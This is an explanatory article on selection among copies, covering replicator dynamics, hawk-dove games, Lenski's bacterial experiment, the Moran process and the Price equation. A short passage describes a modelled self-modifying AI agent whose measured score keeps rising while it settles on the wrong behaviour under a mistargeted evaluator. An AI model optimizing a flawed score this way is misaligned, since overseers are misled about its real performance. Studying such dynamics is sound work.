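# Selection among copies when resources pass from failed strategies to successful ones

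## How copying, variation and a limited pool of resources produce selection

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population caused by inherited differences in how many copies its members leave. Charles Darwin developed the idea for living things, but it applies to anything that comes in copies, including bacteria, computer programs, trading rules that investors copy from one another, and AI models. In many such populations, the copies depend on a limited resource, such as food, memory, money or computing power, and whatever unsuccessful copies lose passes to successful ones. Over many rounds, this transfer changes what the population does, even if nobody planned the result.

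A copy is a member of the population that was made from an earlier member and resembles it. Its strategy is the way it acts, which is inherited and can differ between copies. A lineage is all the copies descended from one founder. The resource pool is the limited supply of what copies need to persist and multiply.

Suppose a pool of 300 units supports copies of three strategies, A, B and C. Each copy uses one unit, and each strategy starts with 100 copies. In every round, a copy of A returns 0.5, a copy of B returns 1.0 and a copy of C returns 1.5. Each strategy then receives a share of the 300 units in proportion to its total return.

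| Units held (share of pool) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 (33.3%) | 100 (33.3%) | 100 (33.3%) |
| After round 1 | 50 (16.7%) | 100 (33.3%) | 150 (50.0%) |
| After round 2 | 21.4 (7.1%) | 85.7 (28.6%) | 192.9 (64.3%) |
| After round 3 | 8.3 (2.8%) | 66.7 (22.2%) | 225 (75.0%) |

In round 1, A lost 50 units and C gained them, while B's holding did not change. In round 2, A lost another 28.6 and B lost 14.3, and all 42.9 went to C. B's return was still 1.0, which had matched the population's average in round 1, but the average had risen to about 1.17 because C now held half the pool. A strategy's new share is its old share times its own return, divided by the average return. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same rule for two competing lineages, and the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory also compares each strategy's return with the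 average.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents this alongside his 1978 version, which requires offspring to inherit only the trait, such as height, and not fitness itself. Most later writers follow the 1978 version, usually summarized as variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.

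Without variation, the population doesn't change. If all 300 copies play C, they return 450 units in total, and the bookkeeper scales that back to 300, which leaves 300 copies playing C.

If the strategies differ but there is no heredity, each new copy picks its strategy at random. C earns 150 units, which go to 50 new copies of each strategy. The units that A and B earn are split the same way, so every round starts with equal thirds and C's advantage never accumulates. Heredity doesn't have to be exact, though. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. If half the new copies inherit their parents' strategy and the other half pick at random, C's share still rises, to 41.7 percent after one round. It levels off near 49 percent,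 where random picking cancels what selection adds each round.

Good performance changes a population only if it leads to more copies. If the bookkeeper instead gives every strategy 100 units regardless of its return, the differences in reproduction disappear. The strategies still return 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so C still earns the most. But C's fitness, the average number of copies that one of its copies contributes to the next round, is 1, the same as A's.

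The three conditions usually produce evolution by natural selection, but Godfrey-Smith collects cases where they don't. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, a bias in inheritance exactly cancels the effect of selection. The same thing happens in the ledger if a third of C's 150 new copies come out as A by mistake. The population then returns to equal thirds, despite having variation, considerable heredity and large differences in fitness. He also considers pure culling, where disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions shift, but he largely accepts the usual view that culling is part of evolution by natural selection, not a full instance of it.

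Selection also reduces the variation it acts on. After ten rounds, C holds 98 percent of the pool and little variation remains. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection alone makes a population more uniform, whether of organisms or machine learning models, and that in nature recombination and mutation renew the differences. (Mutation, in the broad sense that covers programs as well as genes, is any change that enters when a copy is made, whether by accident or on purpose.) Selection also cannot supply a strategy that nobody has. In Lo and Zhao's model, the time a population needs to adapt grows with the logarithm of the better behaviour's initial rarity, and a population that starts without the behaviour never adapts. With the ledger's numbers, C needs about 17 rounds to match B's share if it starts at one in a thousand among copies of B, and about 34 if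 it starts at one in a million.

### What the limit on the pool adds

Selection does not require scarcity, as Lewontin says explicitly. Two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, if the bookkeeper in the ledger example hands out everything the strategies return, with no cap at 300, then after two rounds A has 25 units, B has 100 and C has 225. Their shares are 7.1, 28.6 and 64.3 percent, the same as with the cap.

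Under the cap, B falls to about 5 units after ten rounds, even though it breaks even in every round. Without the cap, it would keep its 100 units indefinitely and only its share of the total would shrink. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so when one strategy gains share, another loses it. When the pool is fixed, losing share also means losing the resources that copies live on, so a strategy that only breaks even shrinks once the others do better.

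A would die out even without a cap, because its units halve every round. B dies out only with a cap, under which its entitlement after fifteen rounds is about 0.7 of a unit, less than one copy needs. A strategy with no copies can return only through mutation. In a small population, chance alone can wipe out a good strategy, an effect biologists call drift. Darwin gave limits a larger role than Lewontin does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every population, even one of elephants, would keep growing unless checked by such things as food, nesting sites, predators and disease.

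### Three ways for resources to change hands

A bookkeeper who divides resources proportionally is a simplification. In real populations, a failed copy's resources pass to others through some process, called a replacement rule. Three kinds of replacement rule are common.

Under one rule, a copy that runs out of what it needs dies, and the offspring of another copy takes its place. *Eusocial reproduction selects for longevity*, a modelling study of social animals, applies this rule to whole colonies. A colony that collapses frees its site, and surviving colonies seed new ones, without anyone having to compare the dead colony with its successor.

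Overwriting requires comparing the copies. A procedure scores them, erases a poor performer even if it could have kept running, and loads a better one's contents into the same memory or machine.

Under the third rule, a copy that performs poorly survives but imitates the strategy of a copy it sees doing better. It keeps its place, and usually its money and memories, so only its old strategy is lost. Lewontin's conditions cover this case because he specifies no mechanism of inheritance and names cultural inheritance as one that would suffice.

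Starvation, overwriting and imitation can all produce the same count. If there are ten copies each of A, B and C, the tally becomes 5, 10 and 15 whether five A's starve and leave room for five new C's, a program writes C over five A's, or five A's switch to C. The three rules differ in the information they require and in what they can pass on. Starvation requires no information about any copy's success, whereas overwriting requires a score and the authority to act on it. Imitators need to see which copies are doing well and what those copies are doing, and they can adopt only what they see. A copy that looks successful but isn't will therefore spread under imitation but die out under starvation.

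### Selection without central design

People often say that the outcome of selection arises without central design. This is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody needs to choose the strategy that becomes common, although somebody may well have written the rule. The bookkeeper's instruction to divide the pool in proportion to returns mentions no strategy, and its author need not know that C exists. If conditions changed so that A returned the most, A would spread under the same instruction. A manager who studied the three strategies, decided that C was best and ordered everyone to use it would produce much the same population, but would have chosen the strategy directly.

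In nature, selection happens even though no one sets a rule for which animals survive or aims for a particular trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Darwin's example of wolves whose longer legs let them catch more prey and leave more long-legged offspring.

Populations differ in how much of the selection process people control. In breeding, people set the standard of success and control copying, while in open selection nobody does either. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, illustrates breeding with horse breeders, who decide which horses mate in order to get faster or smaller ones. A researcher can automate the breeder's role with a fitness function, a formula that scores each program and determines which ones reproduce. Other experiments leave the programs to live or die in a simulated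 world without scoring them.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who work on virus evolution, AI and theoretical biology, make nearly the same distinction for AI systems that can evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" ones. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) disagree about how close AI has come to the ecosystem kind. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

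The distinction between natural and artificial selection concerns control, and both work by the same mechanism. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance for biology in a dichotomy between the two, and Brandon, cited in *The causes of COVID-19*, calls artificial selection just one type of natural selection. People can also control the standard for success without controlling the copying. For example, the organiser of a tournament may publish the scoring rule and then let the entrants copy one another as they please.

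### Selection, learning and growth

Growth alone can look like selection. If every strategy returned 1.5 times the resources it used and the pool had no cap, the population would grow by half each round, but each strategy's share of it would stay the same.

Selection can raise the average return without any learning. In the ledger, the average rises from 1.00 in round 1 to 1.17 in round 2 and 1.29 in round 3 because the good earners become more numerous, although no copy gets better at anything. If every copy had learned to earn 1.5, the average would also have risen, but each strategy would have kept its third of the pool. Lo and Zhao separate the two effects in a population where one lineage already behaves in the best way and the other does not. The distance between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour equals the second lineage's share times that lineage's own distance.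 If its share is 80 percent and its distance is 0.5, the population is 0.4 away. Selection can bring the population to 0.2 by halving the share, and learning can do the same by halving the lineage's distance.

Learning and selection can happen at once, particularly where copies inherit what their parents learned. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning then gradually weakens selection, because the lineages grow alike until neither has much of an advantage. Imitation has features of both, since the copy that switches has learned something, and one strategy has spread through the population at another's expense because it was more successful. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose scheme *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* develops, used the term more broadly and counted one person's learning as selection among behaviours. The narrower sense, in which selection happens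 only to populations of copies, distinguishes an average that rises because copies learn from one that rises because more successful copies spread.

### Four questions to put to any case

Four questions make it possible to compare a flask of bacteria with a market of traders. What does copying pass on? How do the copies come to differ? Which resource does a failure free, and by what rule does it reach someone else? Who or what sets the standard of success? In the ledger, copying passes on a fixed strategy, the only differences are those present at the start, units move in proportion to returns, and the standard is the return per unit.

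The standard for selecting copies often matters most, because it can differ from what its author wanted. Lo and Zhao model an agent that generates variants of itself and keeps whichever an evaluator scores highest. When the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent's measured performance keeps improving while the agent settles on the wrong behaviour, and generating more variants speeds this up.

Researchers have studied selection in several populations of AI systems, and describing these requires three more terms. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a language model given instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a trading account, to carry out a task. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any request, so two agents built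 on the same model can follow different strategies if their prompts differ.

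## Hawks and doves: the replicator equation worked through

In the ledger, a copy of C returned 1.5 whether C was rare or held the whole pool. In many populations, however, a strategy's payoff depends on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists call this frequency dependence. Under it, selection can leave every member of the population worse off than before.

The standard example comes from animal fights. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of the same species so rarely fight to kill. In many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint by saying that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for an advantage to the individual, and treated a fight as a game whose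 payoffs measure reproductive success.

The hawk-dove game is similar to their model but simpler. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses 4. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. Two doves split the prize.

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
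|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Copying passes on each strategy without error, so the only variation is in the starting mix. A strategy that does badly loses places in the population to strategies that do better than average. How well a hawk does depends on how many other hawks it meets, not on a standard that someone has set.

If 10 percent of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk earns 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 on average. A dove earns 0.9, and the population's average is 0.98.

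### From counting copies to the equation

Suppose a strategy has n copies in a population of N, so its share x is n/N. Each copy leaves f copies in the next round, and the average over the whole population is m. The strategy then has nf copies out of Nm, and its new share is

x′ = x · f / m

This is the rule behind the ledger's table. (It is also, with different names for the quantities, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities.)

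A strategy with share x and payoff f changes its share by x(f − m)/m, where m is the average payoff weighted by share. Because m is that average, the changes add up to zero across all strategies. The above-average strategies therefore gain exactly as much share as the below-average ones lose.

Negative payoffs cause a problem because a share can't be negative. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) solves it by counting the payoff as copies added to the one that already exists, so f is 1 plus the payoff. A payoff of −1 then means the animal dies without offspring. Under this rule, the hawks' share rises from 10 percent to 0.1 × 2.7/1.98, or 13.6 percent, in one round.

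For populations in which births and deaths happen all the time, Taylor and Jonker let each strategy's numbers grow exponentially at a rate equal to its payoff. The strategy's numbers then grow at rate f and the population at rate m. A fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, so

dx/dt = x(f − m)

This is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker introduced it and it was named in 1983, though the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*). When hawks make up 10 percent of the population, their share initially rises at 0.1 × (1.7 − 0.98) = 0.072 per unit of time, and the doves' share changes at 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.98) = −0.072.

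### The same equation without births or deaths

The replicator equation also holds when strategies spread by imitation, without anyone dying. Suppose individuals occasionally look at another member of the population, picked at random. If the other is doing better, they copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Otherwise they keep their own.

When 10 percent of the population are hawks, 90 percent of the individuals looking at others are doves, and each has a 10 percent chance of seeing a hawk. The hawks' payoff is higher by 0.8, so doves become hawks at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, the same as before, and no hawks become doves.

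In the general case, let any two strategies have shares x and y and payoffs f and g. If f is larger, individuals switch from the second strategy to the first at rate xy(f − g). If g is larger, they switch back at rate xy(g − f). Either way, the first strategy's net gain is xy(f − g). Summing over all its rivals gives x(f − m), which is the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, Helbing derives the equation this way for a population of constant size and dates the copying rule to his own 1992 work.

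Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gives a reason to copy in proportion to the difference in payoffs rather than copy anyone who is ahead. He considered people who choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain payoffs, remember nothing from earlier rounds and can see one other person's action and result. He found that proportional copying was the best of the rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the odds. Copying anyone who is ahead can lower expected payoffs.

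For example, suppose one action always yields 1, and another yields 1.2 six times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.72. The risky action is ahead in 60 percent of comparisons between the two, so people who copy anyone ahead of them move towards the worse action. Proportional copying weights each switch by the size of the difference, so the pull towards the risky action is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the pull towards the safe one is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

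The individuals don't need to know anyone's average payoff. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that comparing the results of single contests is enough, provided that the population is very large and the chance of copying is strictly proportional to the difference. The replicator equation is a good first model of imitation, but it no longer describes the population if the chance of copying follows some other curve, as in a popular rule that lets people sometimes copy a less successful neighbour by mistake. For instance, Hofbauer and Sigmund note that when everyone copies whoever is ahead, a strategy spreads if its payoff beats the median payoff, not the mean.

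### Selection can lower everyone's payoff

Proportional copying raises the average payoff in Schlag's main model, where an action's payoff doesn't depend on how many people choose it, but the same copying rule can lower the average payoff in the hawk-dove game.

When hawks have share x, a hawk earns 2 − 3x and a dove earns 1 − x. Hawks are ahead as long as x is below one half. The replicator equation gives this course from a start at 10 percent:

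| Time | Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 28.0% | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 35.7% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 44.6% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 49.6% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The population settles at 50 percent hawks, where everyone earns 0.5. In a population of only doves, everyone would earn 1. So when a few hawks enter such a population, selection halves the average payoff, even though it favours the better-paid strategy at every moment. If the population instead starts at 90 percent hawks, the average rises from −0.62 to 0.5.

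Selection leads to a worse outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When a share y of the population defects, defectors earn 5 − 4y on average and cooperators earn 3 − 3y. Defectors therefore earn 2 − y more, which is positive for every possible y, so selection never stops at a mixture of the two. A population that starts with a few defectors ends up with only defectors, and its average payoff falls from nearly 3 to 1.

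The average payoff does rise when payoffs don't depend on frequency. Its rate of change is the sum of each strategy's rate of change, x(f − m), times that strategy's payoff. This sum equals the variance of the payoffs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A variance is never negative, so the average payoff can't fall, and it stops rising only when every strategy still present earns the same. In discrete rounds the average rises by the variance divided by the current average. In the ledger's first round the returns had a variance of 0.167 and an average of 1, which accounts for the rise to 1.17. This result is a special case of the Price equation.

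In the hawk-dove game, the variance term still raises the average payoff, at a rate of 0.0576 when 10 percent of the population are hawks. But the growing share of hawks lowers the payoffs of both hawks and doves, which reduces the average at a rate of 0.0864. The average therefore falls at a net rate of 0.0288 per unit of time.

Frequency dependence does not always lower the average. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the average also rises in games where both players in an encounter always receive the same payoff, so that neither can gain at the other's expense. In the other two games, the average falls because a strategy can spread by taking from those it meets.

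### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, selection eliminates any small group that uses a different one. Maynard Smith and Price give an exact test. The established strategy must do better against itself than a newcomer does against it. If the two do equally well in these common encounters, only the rare encounters with newcomers can separate them, so the established strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

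Neither hawk nor dove passes the test, because a lone hawk among doves earns 2 where they earn 1, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 where they earn −1. An animal that plays hawk at random half the time does pass. Hawks and doves both earn 0.5 against it, the same as it earns against its own kind, so the tie-break applies. It earns −0.5 against a hawk, more than the −1 a hawk earns against another hawk, and 1.5 against a dove, more than the 1 a dove earns against another dove. A population of half pure hawks and half pure doves is stable in the same way, and Taylor and Jonker apply the term to the mix as a whole.

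Maynard Smith and Price used five strategies and called the peaceful one Mouse. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so all-out fighting wasn't stable. They judged that Retaliator, which fights harmlessly until attacked and then attacks back, was stable.

Retaliator is not quite stable by their own exact test. Neither Retaliator nor Mouse attacks first, so each averages 29.0 against itself and against the other, and the tie-break fails too. Mouse can therefore become more common by chance. They calculate that once Mouse passes 7 percent, Retaliator gives way to Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally attacks to see whether the opponent will hit back. Their answer to the original puzzle still holds, since Retaliator and Prober-Retaliator both mostly fight harmlessly.

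The test for stability doesn't describe how a population changes over time, and Taylor and Jonker wrote down their equation partly to check whether the two agree. Apart from some borderline cases, a population near an evolutionarily stable mix returns to it under the continuous equation, but so do populations near some mixes that fail the test. In Taylor and Jonker's example, with three strategies, a small group made up of the first two in a ratio of 18 to 17 would earn more on average than the established population. But most of the earnings go to the group's second type, which multiplies faster, so the group loses its winning ratio and the population circles back to where it was. The group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members passed some of their reproductive success to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* calls the fit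 between the two kinds of stability imperfect at best.

### Rock-paper-scissors and populations that never settle

With two strategies, the replicator equation allows only a few outcomes. One strategy takes over, the two settle at a stable mix, or whichever is common enough at the start wins. With three, the shares can rise and fall in cycles.

Let a win in rock-paper-scissors pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and start with 60 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. Paper earns 0.4, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.4, so paper spreads at the expense of scissors. Scissors recovers as paper becomes common, and rock recovers as scissors becomes common. The population passes through 60 percent paper, then 60 percent scissors, and returns to 60 percent rock. Under the continuous equation, the product of the three shares stays at its starting value of 0.024. The product would be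 0.037 at even thirds and 0 if a strategy died out, so the population never reaches either state.

The shares move in a circle only if wins and losses are equal in size. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general condition, which for a symmetrical game reduces to comparing the two. If the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat, the shares spiral in to one third each. If it is smaller, they spiral outwards, and each strategy in turn takes over nearly the whole population before the next one displaces it. With four or more strategies, the shares can move chaotically.

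The outcome also depends on whether change comes continuously or in rounds. Under Taylor and Jonker's discrete rule, the first round takes the population to 60 percent rock, 28 percent paper and 12 percent scissors, and the product of the three shares drops to 0.020. The population has overshot the circle it would follow in continuous time. It overshoots again in later rounds and keeps moving further from even thirds, although the payoffs are the same. Smaller steps reduce the effect.

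### What the equation leaves out

Smooth changes in share require an infinite population or an average over many populations, because a single finite population is also subject to drift. Helbing's example is the contest between VHS and Betamax video, in which people benefited from owning the same format as others. If two equally good formats start with exactly half the market each, the equation keeps them there. In a real market, chance puts one format ahead and it goes on to win, so almost no single market stays at the 50 percent average over many such markets.

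The equation also assumes perfect copying. Helbing adds a term for spontaneous switches between strategies, which keeps unsuccessful strategies from dying out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if individuals switch at random at a rate of 1 percent in each direction, cooperators remain indefinitely at roughly 1 percent of the population.

Like the ledger, the equation can't produce a strategy that nobody has, since it only multiplies existing shares. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls imitation "non-innovative" because it has the same limit. An all-dove population keeps its payoff of 1 forever, though adding one hawk would start the payoff falling toward 0.5.

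The hawk-dove and prisoner's dilemma calculations assume that any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that when individuals play only against their neighbours and copy only them, strategies that would otherwise disappear can survive in clusters.

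## Bacteria in a flask: biological evolution as a special case

The replicator equation leaves out chance and new strategies, and both have mattered in a laboratory experiment that has run, with a few breaks, since 1988. The biologist Richard Lenski started it with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, as nearly identical as he could make them, to find out how they would evolve in identical surroundings. In Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), he said he wanted to "just let the bacteria evolve".

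Every day, a researcher moves one hundredth of each culture into a flask of fresh medium and does not grow the rest any further. The bacteria multiply until they use up the glucose, the resource that limits their growth, and then stop until the next transfer. Growing back a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings, so each day spans that many generations.

The pipette takes one cell in a hundred regardless of type. On average, each type has the same share before and after the transfer, so selection comes from unequal growth between transfers. Suppose a rare mutant goes through 10 percent more doublings than the other cells in the same time. While they multiply by 100, it multiplies by 100 to the power 1.1, or about 158. If 1,000 mutants entered the flask yesterday, about 1,580 enter the next one, while the number of other cells entering stays the same. In a lecture on laboratory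 yeast, Desai defined fitness as how many offspring get through the dilution.

Copying passes on the genome. These bacteria don't exchange genes, so they differ only through spontaneous mutations. Discarding cells frees room in the flask, and each day's new glucose goes to whichever cells take it up first. Lenski chose the medium and the dilution, but nobody scores the bacteria or picks the survivors.

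### How much fitness has risen

Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that come back to life when thawed, so researchers can make bacteria compete with their own ancestors. They mix an evolved population with a reference strain whose colonies have a different colour, and count both before and after the two have grown together. Fitness in this experiment means the evolved population's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. After 50,000 generations, a typical population had a fitness about 70 percent above the ancestor's, according to Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*

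Most of that gain came early. Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to fitness, measured relative to the ancestor, over the first 50,000 generations. After t generations, the first curve gives a fitness of 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which levels off at 1.70. The second gives (0.00515t + 1) to the power 0.095, which grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

| Generation | Curve without a ceiling | Curve with a ceiling |
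|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |

The curves are hard to tell apart until late in the experiment. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions to test them over generations 40,000 to 60,000 (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). They used nine populations, because the standard test no longer worked on the other three. Fitness rose in all nine, by 5.1 percent on average. Both curves predicted smaller gains, 1.3 percent with a ceiling and 3.9 percent without one. No finite experiment can show that fitness has no limit, but these populations were clearly not close to one.

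A fitness of 1.7 describes what happens when the evolved bacteria and their ancestor compete for the same glucose. It doesn't mean that the flask holds 70 percent more bacteria. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations, grown separately, yield fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestor.

A population's measured fitness also depends on how researchers calculate it. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, re-analysed the competition data and calculated the evolved bacteria's advantage both per generation and per daily cycle. The advantage rose over the long term by both measures, but the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point and gave different populations as the fittest overall.

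The experiment is still running. It spent three years at the University of Texas at Austin and restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reported in late November that the laboratory had just frozen the samples for generation 82,500.

### The population that evolved citrate use

The medium also contains citrate, which makes iron easier for the cells to obtain. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask evolved the ability to do so, and the flask became visibly cloudier because it held many more bacteria. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) first reported the change in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that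 no other population had evolved the ability 30 years into the experiment.

Lenski doesn't think a shortage of mutations caused the delay, since billions had occurred in each population. The cells carried a gene for bringing citrate in, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. It became active when a rearrangement of the DNA put it next to a different switch. Even then, the cells needed further mutations to grow well on citrate.

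Researchers disagree about how remarkable this was. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that citrate users with the same kind of mutation appeared within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only source of carbon. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, judged the argument over such results to be more about semantics than science. The findings seem compatible. When citrate is the only food, a cell that uses it even poorly outgrows cells that can't use it at all. In Lenski's flasks, a poor citrate user still had to compete for glucose.

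### Good mutants lose to better ones

Because the bacteria don't exchange genes, two useful mutations that arise in different cells can't end up together in one descendant. The two lineages compete instead, and the one with the smaller advantage usually dies out. Biologists call this clonal interference.

Suppose 10 percent of a population carry a mutation that raises fitness by 5 percent per generation, and 1 percent carry a different mutation that raises it by 10 percent. At first both spread at the expense of the unmutated cells. The first mutation reaches 36 percent of the population after about 47 generations, when the average fitness has risen to that of its carriers. Its carriers are then less fit than average, and their share falls to 9 percent by generation 100 and below 1 percent by generation 150. The mutation still raises fitness by 5 percent, but a better one displaces it, as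 happened to strategy B in the ledger.

Interference also often makes a successful mutation spread more slowly than its advantage would suggest, because the rivals that have become common alongside it tend to be strong. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* follows one mutation that took over. None of 51 sampled cells carried it at generation 500, 14 of 31 did at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 did at generation 1,500.

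*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports prominent clonal interference in nine of Lenski's twelve populations. It is also common in other evolution experiments. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* found that in three of them, 63 percent of the mutations that reached a detectable frequency later declined, and more than half of those had disappeared by the end.

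In some flasks, two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, although Lenski and his colleagues had expected each winner to drive its competitors extinct. In one of these flasks, the first lineage is better at taking up glucose and the second is better at feeding on acetate, a waste product that the cells release. This is another case of frequency dependence, because the acetate feeders do best when they are rare and acetate is plentiful. Such coexistence may not be typical of evolution in a constant environment. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* found widespread clonal interference in yeast as well, but questioned whether stable coexistence is generally important.

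### Chance and the Moran process

Drift eliminates most beneficial mutations before they are common enough to interfere with other lineages. A new mutation starts in a single cell, and that cell may die or be discarded however good its genes are.

The mathematician Patrick Moran proposed a simple model of this in 1958. At each step, one copy in a population of N reproduces and one dies, and the offspring takes the dead copy's place. Fitter copies are more likely to reproduce, but all are equally likely to die. Without further mutation, a single lineage eventually makes up the whole population, which is called fixation.

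Suppose i of the N copies are mutants, each with r times the fitness of an ordinary copy. The number of mutants rises when a mutant reproduces and an ordinary copy dies, which has a probability proportional to ri × (N − i). It falls when an ordinary copy reproduces and a mutant dies, which has a probability proportional to (N − i) × i. A rise is therefore r times as likely as a fall, whatever i is.

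This makes it possible to work out the chance of fixation, p. Because rises are r times as likely as falls, the quantity (1/r)^i stays the same on average from one step to the next. It starts at 1/r, with one mutant. It ends at 1 if the mutants die out and at 1/r^N if they take over. So 1/r must equal (1 − p) + p/r^N, which gives

p = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If r is 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In that case, all N copies have the same chance, 1/N, of founding the final population.

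| Mutant's relative fitness | Chance of takeover, N = 10 | Chance of takeover, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 0.0003% |

In a population of 100, a single copy with a 10 percent advantage fails to take over about ten times in eleven. A larger population barely changes its chance of success, which can't fall below 1 − 1/r, also about 9 percent. But selection separates good mutants from bad ones more reliably in larger populations. A single mutant with a 10 percent disadvantage takes over more than 6 percent of the time in a population of ten, but almost never in a population of 100. A good mutant is most likely to be lost at the start. Once it has ten copies out of 100, its chance of taking over is 61 percent.

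The daily transfer of Lenski's bacteria has a similar effect to replacement one at a time. A cell that mutates just before the transfer has a 99 percent chance of being left behind. An ordinary cell that enters a flask at the start of the day has about 100 descendants by the end, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is transferred. For the mutant with 158 descendants, the chance is 80 percent, so one such lineage in five still disappears on its first day despite its advantage.

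### The Price equation

The Moran process follows a lineage through time. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 instead divides any change in a population's average from one round to the next into a part due to selection and a part due to copying.

Let z be the value of some trait in a copy, such as a cell's size, and f the number of offspring it leaves. Let d be the difference between its offspring's average value and its own, and m the population's average of f. Then

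change in average z = cov(f, z)/m + average(f × d)/m

The first term is selection. The covariance, cov(f, z), is the average of f times z, minus the average of f times the average of z. It is positive when copies with a high z leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. The second term is change during copying. It weights each parent's d in proportion to its number of offspring, so a parent with few offspring contributes little, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes.

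For example, four cells of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 might leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. Their average size is 2.5, and they leave one offspring each on average. The average of f times z is 3.25, so the covariance is 3.25 − 1 × 2.5 = 0.75. If every offspring is 0.2 smaller than its parent, the second term is −0.2, so the average size should rise by 0.55, to 3.05. The four offspring have sizes 1.8, 2.8, 3.8 and 3.8, which average 3.05.

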